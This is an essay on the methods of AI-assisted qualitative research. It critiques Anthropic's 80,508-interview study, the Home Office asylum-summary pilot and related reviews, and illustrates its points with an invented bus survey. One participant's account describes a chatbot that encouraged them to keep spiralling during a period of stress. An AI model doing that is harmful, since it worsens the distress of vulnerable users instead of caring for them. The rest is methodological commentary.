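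Anthropic gives readers both levels of detail, so they can see the effect of the grouping. It also had to decide how many concerns to include in its chart. The chart has 13 entries and ends with existential risk at 6.7%, while the text mentions smaller concerns, such as bias and discrimination at 5% (about 4,000 people).

### One label or several

Claude assigned each person only one main hope but could assign them several concerns. Anthropic explains that people tended to describe several distinct worries, 2.3 on average. Allowing multiple concerns is reasonable, but it means the percentages for hopes and concerns aren't comparable.

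The way people are counted can change which of two themes appears more common. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of people, while 16.3% were concerned about cognitive atrophy, the loss of thinking skills through relying on AI. But when Anthropic counted everyone who discussed either subject substantively anywhere in the interview, 33% described learning as a benefit and 17% described cognitive atrophy as a harm.

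The increase from 8.4% to 33% is only partly due to the number of labels. The larger figure also includes benefits people had already experienced, while the smaller one covers only what they most wanted in future. In an invented example that isolates the effect of the labels, ten people tell the bus company what would make them travel by bus more often, and the analyst treats the first request in each answer as the main one.

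| Answer | Main theme | All themes |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheaper tickets. A shelter would help too." | Fares | Fares; Shelters |
| "The fare's too high, and I get soaked at the stop." | Fares | Fares; Shelters |
| "Bring the price down." | Fares | Fares |
| "Lower fares, then somewhere dry to wait." | Fares | Fares; Shelters |
| "A bus after 8pm. There's no shelter either." | Later buses | Later buses; Shelters |
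| "Run later, and put a roof on the stop." | Later buses | Later buses; Shelters |
| "I need a later bus home." | Later buses | Later buses |
| "Come on time, and give us a shelter for when you don't." | Punctuality | Punctuality; Shelters |
| "Turn up when you say you will." | Punctuality | Punctuality |
| "A shelter at my stop." | Shelters | Shelters |

When each person's answer gets one label, fares come first with four people, followed by later buses with three, punctuality with two and shelters with one. When an answer can get several labels, shelters come first with seven and the other counts stay the same, because many people want shelters but few mention them first.

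The single labels estimate what matters most to each person, while the multiple labels show how many people raised a subject at all. A company choosing one improvement might want both rankings, since a shelter could please seven people without persuading many of them to take the bus. Publishing both counts would take one extra column.

Assigning a single label also requires a rule for choosing the main hope. Anthropic Interviewer asked people what achieving their hope would make possible, and some who first mentioned productivity went on to talk about their families. A person who wanted AI to answer emails might be placed under professional excellence based on their first answer, but under time freedom based on their last. The 11.1% for time freedom therefore depends partly on the follow-up questions.

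One participant published their whole interview in *anthropic research subject #80,508*. They wanted help with research, organising and planning so they could act like an orchestra conductor in their own projects. That could reasonably count as life management, professional excellence or creative expression.

The same participant raised mental health only at the end, when Claude asked whether they wanted to discuss anything else. They described a period of stress in which a chatbot had encouraged them to keep spiralling. Anthropic's chart of concerns is labelled as drawing on answers to an earlier question, about ways AI could develop that would conflict with people's values. If Claude counted only those answers, it would have missed this participant's account of mental health.

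### Wording the findings

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a sentence that said 67% of people globally viewed AI positively. The new version said that 67% of interviewees expressed "net positive sentiment". The original wording had presented a finding about Claude users as one about people worldwide.

In the same article, "neutral or negative" would also probably be a more accurate label than "negative". Claude rated each interview's sentiment from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted ratings of 5 or more as positive. A chart of regional differences gives the average rate of negative sentiment as 33%, which is everyone outside the 67% rated positive. The "negative" group therefore appears to include people who scored 4, the middle of the scale.

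A sentence can also claim more than the counts behind it support. The article says that hope and alarm "coexist as tensions within each person". Its strongest example is emotional support, which 16% of people described as a benefit, while 12% worried about emotional dependence. Since 22% raised at least one of these, about 6% raised both:

$$16\% + 12\% - 22\% = 6\%$$

About 6% of people expressed this particular tension, three times the 2% expected if its two sides were unrelated, so the link is real and interesting. But the other 94% did not express it. The interviewer also asked everyone for a hope and then for a concern, so most people were likely to express both. Anthropic points out that the strength of the link varies between subjects, so the order of the questions cannot explain all of it. That is a good defence of the pattern, though "within some people" would describe it better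 than "within each person".

Reports also need to distinguish what people say they do from what they do. In an earlier test of the interviewer with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) found that 65% described AI's main role in their work as collaborative. In a separate analysis of Claude conversations, only 47% of tasks were collaborative. The samples and units differ, so the gap doesn't show that people misreported their habits, but it does make "most professionals say they collaborate with AI" a safer claim than "most professionals collaborate with AI".

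Quotations can change the emphasis again. Anthropic's running text about what AI had already done for people includes one quotation on productivity, the largest category at 32%, and four on emotional support, at 6%, including one from a Ukrainian soldier. Anthropic says the emotional support accounts were among the most affecting and states the 6% figure beside them. The extra quotations are defensible because readers need more help understanding the soldier's experience than understanding how AI saves time at work. Without the percentage, though, readers could easily think emotional support was the more common experience.

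Claude picked out representative quotations, and staff checked those selected for publication for identifying details. The article doesn't explain who made the final selection or whether anyone checked how well each quotation fitted its theme. Under "Misinformation", which Anthropic defines by examples such as deepfakes and propaganda, one person complains about the "fact-check tax" of using an assistant that is often wrong. That complaint fits "Unreliability" better, since Anthropic's definition of that theme includes the burden of verification.

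An Indian lawyer's quotation appears in two versions. The longer one says that Shakespeare's English "felt beyond my abilities", and the shorter one leaves this out without marking the cut, though the meaning hardly changes. Anthropic also removed the names of other companies' AI products but left Claude's in, so readers can tell when people praise or blame Claude but not when they are talking about a competitor.

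### A company that studies its own users

Anthropic chose the participants, supplied the interviewer and the classifier, and wrote the report. All the interviewees used Claude and had agreed to take part, so they probably found AI more useful than most people do. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish good news, but it also uses the responses to improve its models and services, which gives it a practical reason to learn about problems.

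Anthropic published plenty of unflattering results. Unreliability was the most common concern, and in one published quotation the speaker blames Claude for reinforcing their distorted view of their family. Another team might still have chosen different themes. For example, none of the 13 concerns in the chart is specifically about distrust of AI companies, although people with that concern may appear under "Governance". In a later Anthropic survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The two results aren't comparable, because respondents to the later survey were asked about trust directly and came from a different population, but an outside team might well have made distrust a separate theme.

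The order of the questions could also affect the balance. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay that cites the study's appendix, reports substantive answers from 97.6% of people about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. Some people may have had no concerns, but Anthropic acknowledges that others may have put less effort into the later question. In that case, the concerns are undercounted.

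In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that an AI interviewer produces qualitative data but cannot do qualitative inquiry. They write that it has no life history to share with participants and cannot reflect on how its presence affects what people tell it. They add that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the interviewer's follow-up questions.

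The argument about life history, like the case against AI in reflexive analysis, is weaker when the aim is only to count concerns. The missing prompts matter whatever the aim, because without them nobody outside the company can check whether the follow-up questions steered people towards subjects such as family and free time.

*Compacting* raises a similar concern about the analysts, which is whether people can understand others in the same way if a machine conducts the interviews and another summarises them. It compares the study with the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor*, a late-1990s interview project with about 60,000 participants. In that project, the team leader in Bosnia and Herzegovina described a note-taker crying silently during a discussion, and local researchers often worked until dawn writing up their notes.

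Anthropic's researchers read some of the material and report that it moved them. Reading all 80,508 interviews would take about 6,700 hours at five minutes each, so a small team could have read only a fraction. It would help readers to know how large that fraction was and how the team chose it.

The problem of control is more serious in a follow-up report, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). The interviewer did not ask directly about many of the characteristics the report analyses, so Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from what they happened to mention. Anthropic states that these inferences could be wrong and that structured surveys should confirm the findings.

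The average productivity rating was 5.1 on a 7-point scale, where 1 meant less productive, 2 meant no change, and 3 through 7 meant gains. In the same report, the scale for the speed of people's work put no change at 4, so a reader who saw only the two averages would probably misinterpret one of them. The productivity average also excludes the 42% of people who gave no clear indication either way.

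flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a blog post about the follow-up, points out that Anthropic rebuilt the productivity scale after an earlier version produced almost nothing but 6s and 7s. Rebuilding a scale to separate the answers is legitimate if the report explains the new labels, as this one does. The post's best point is about denominators. Only about a quarter of interviewees indicated who benefits from AI's productivity gains, so although most of those people named themselves, flyingpenguin calculates that they make up about 18% of the whole sample.

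The post also accuses Anthropic of deliberately dropping outside reviewers, but its evidence is a difference between the acknowledgements in two papers, which can't establish a motive. Outside review would still be a good remedy. Independent researchers could recode a random sample of interviews without seeing Claude's labels, or write their own list of themes before seeing Anthropic's. For the test with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic released all the transcripts with the participants' consent, so anyone can try a different selection. Releasing the larger set would be harder because people shared more personal stories and would have to consent.

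### Participants as editors

Participants could also help choose and word the findings, since they know what they meant and, unlike the company, have no product to promote. The participant who published their interview could have checked Claude's label only because they had saved a copy, as the conversation did not stay in their chat history.

At its simplest, participant checking means sending people their own answers, along with the themes assigned to those answers, and asking what is wrong. The Norwegian food researchers did something similar with quotations. In the bus survey, the wheelchair user would see that the published findings did not mention the broken ramp and could object. The company would still have to decide what to do about the objection. It should also report how many people replied, because those who reply may differ from those who don't.

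Participants can also vote on the wording of a summary. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, using a system they call the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group in the UK each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then rated the leading drafts and criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new versions for a final vote.

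Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators a modest 56% of the time, and the mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The experiment still shows that people can correct a model's summary of their views and that the model can use the corrections. Tessler and colleagues also found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's.

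The Habermas Machine, however, looks for statements that a group can endorse, while a research synthesis needs to show where people disagree. In the invented survey about bus stops, 36 people wanted a stop closer to them and 24 wanted fewer stops. A vote between "Add more stops", "Remove some stops" and "Review where buses stop" could easily favour the third, which hides that disagreement, because nobody has much reason to oppose it.

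For a synthesis, it would be better to ask each side whether the report states its view fairly. The people who want fewer stops can judge a sentence about their own position and correct it without needing a majority. The company could keep using votes for decisions that belong to the whole group, such as which problem to fix first. Even then, it would need a separate way to handle safety problems, since 5,000 passengers would probably rank a wheelchair ramp near the bottom.

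### A summary of one asylum interview

Participant checking matters most when a summary concerns one person. The UK Home Office has tested a language-model tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Claimants reportedly do not see these summaries.

A misread answer can do more harm in an asylum case than in a survey of thousands, where it barely changes a percentage, because the interview may be the main evidence and no other answers can offset the error. Suppose a claimant says that soldiers came to the house twice, and the summary mentions one visit. An official who compares the summary with the claimant's written statement might see a contradiction and doubt the whole account. The claimant could spot the mistake immediately, but only if shown the summary in a language they understood.

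The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the AI summary tool saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, and that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The Home Office removed these summaries from the pilot. That was the right decision, but it depended on someone noticing the faults. Officials can easily see that a reference is missing, but to notice that a summary has left out a visit by soldiers, they would have to read the transcript, which is the work the summary is supposed to reduce.

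A summary with references could still help the official find the relevant parts of the transcript, but using it in place of the transcript is much riskier. The Home Office could reduce that risk by giving the claimant and their lawyer the same summary as the official and recording any corrections before a decision. This would take some of the 23 minutes, but the claimant is the one person who knows what the interview left out.

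### How much published studies disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 journal articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. Of these, 93% used OpenAI's GPT models, so the performance figures describe older models, though the reporting habits may have lasted longer.

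| What the studies reported | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No model settings | 56 | 75% |
| The temperature | 13 | 17% |
| At least part of a prompt | 46 | 61% |
| No details of the prompts | 10 | 13% |
| No information on how researchers accessed the model | 34 | 45% |

Kempny and colleagues also report that 97% of the studies incorporated human verification. This is weak evidence that nearly all the teams checked their results, because the matching count of 73 studies appears in a table of ethical topics, under "human oversight necessity", with the description "Need for manual review". A team could state that the output needs review without reviewing it. The entry also cites only 46 studies, and the 97% figure doesn't show what the teams read or changed.

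Agreement between models and people ranged from 36% to 99%, but this range combines different tasks and definitions of agreement, so its midpoint has no useful meaning. In one study of Japanese interviews in the review, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on descriptive themes such as "personal experience", but only about 30% of the time on themes that required cultural and emotional interpretation, such as "fate". Reporting only an average would hide this difference.

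The same research team is developing a reporting guideline called COREQ+LLM and published its plan in 2025. The guideline extends the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research (COREQ), a 32-item checklist from 2007 for interview and focus-group studies. It is meant to cover the model and its settings, the prompts, the validation, and how researchers used the output in their analysis.

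Kempny and colleagues acknowledge that checklists can encourage box-ticking and that COREQ doesn't suit every qualitative method. Reporting model settings, such as temperature, helps another team repeat the computation but reveals little about editorial selection. A team could report the exact temperature and still omit that an editor had dropped half of the themes.

The most useful addition would be a record of what people changed. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic reserved the right to review their work on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Readers can see from these grounds why staff might have asked for a change. With a count of the changes and a note of what the reviewers saw, they could also judge how much difference the review made.

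The bus company could put the following on one page. The figures for late buses come from the earlier worked example, and the rest are invented.

| What readers need to know | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Who answered, and which answers the company excluded | "We received 5,200 answers and removed 200 duplicates. People chose whether to respond, so they may not represent all residents." |
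| Who did the analysis, and what interest they have in it | "Our own staff did the analysis. A passenger group reviewed the list of themes before publication." |
| What people were asked | "We asked one question: 'What would make you use the bus more often?' There were no follow-up questions." |
| Which model and instructions the company used | "The appendix gives the model's name and version, the dates, the settings and every prompt." |
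| What people read | "Two analysts read 400 random answers in full, without seeing the model's labels. They also read every answer that fitted no theme." |
| What people changed | "The model proposed 20 themes. We merged six of them into two, dropped one and added 'Injuries on board', which left 16. The appendix gives the reason for each change." |
| How the company counted | "One answer can count towards several themes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%." |
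| How accurate the counts are | "The model found complaints about late buses in 12% of answers. After correction, our estimate is 16%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points." |
| How the company chose the quotations | "The model suggested ten for each theme and an editor chose two, including one that disagreed where possible. An ellipsis marks every cut." |
| What the company left out | "This summary covers four of the 16 themes. The appendix lists the other 12 with their counts." |

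For confidential interviews, the team may have to withhold the quotations and describe rare themes in general terms. It can still publish the number of themes it dropped or merged, and let an independent reader who has agreed to confidentiality compare the longlist with the final report. The entry on omissions, where a reader of the bus survey would find "Access and safety", takes very little work because the company already has the list.
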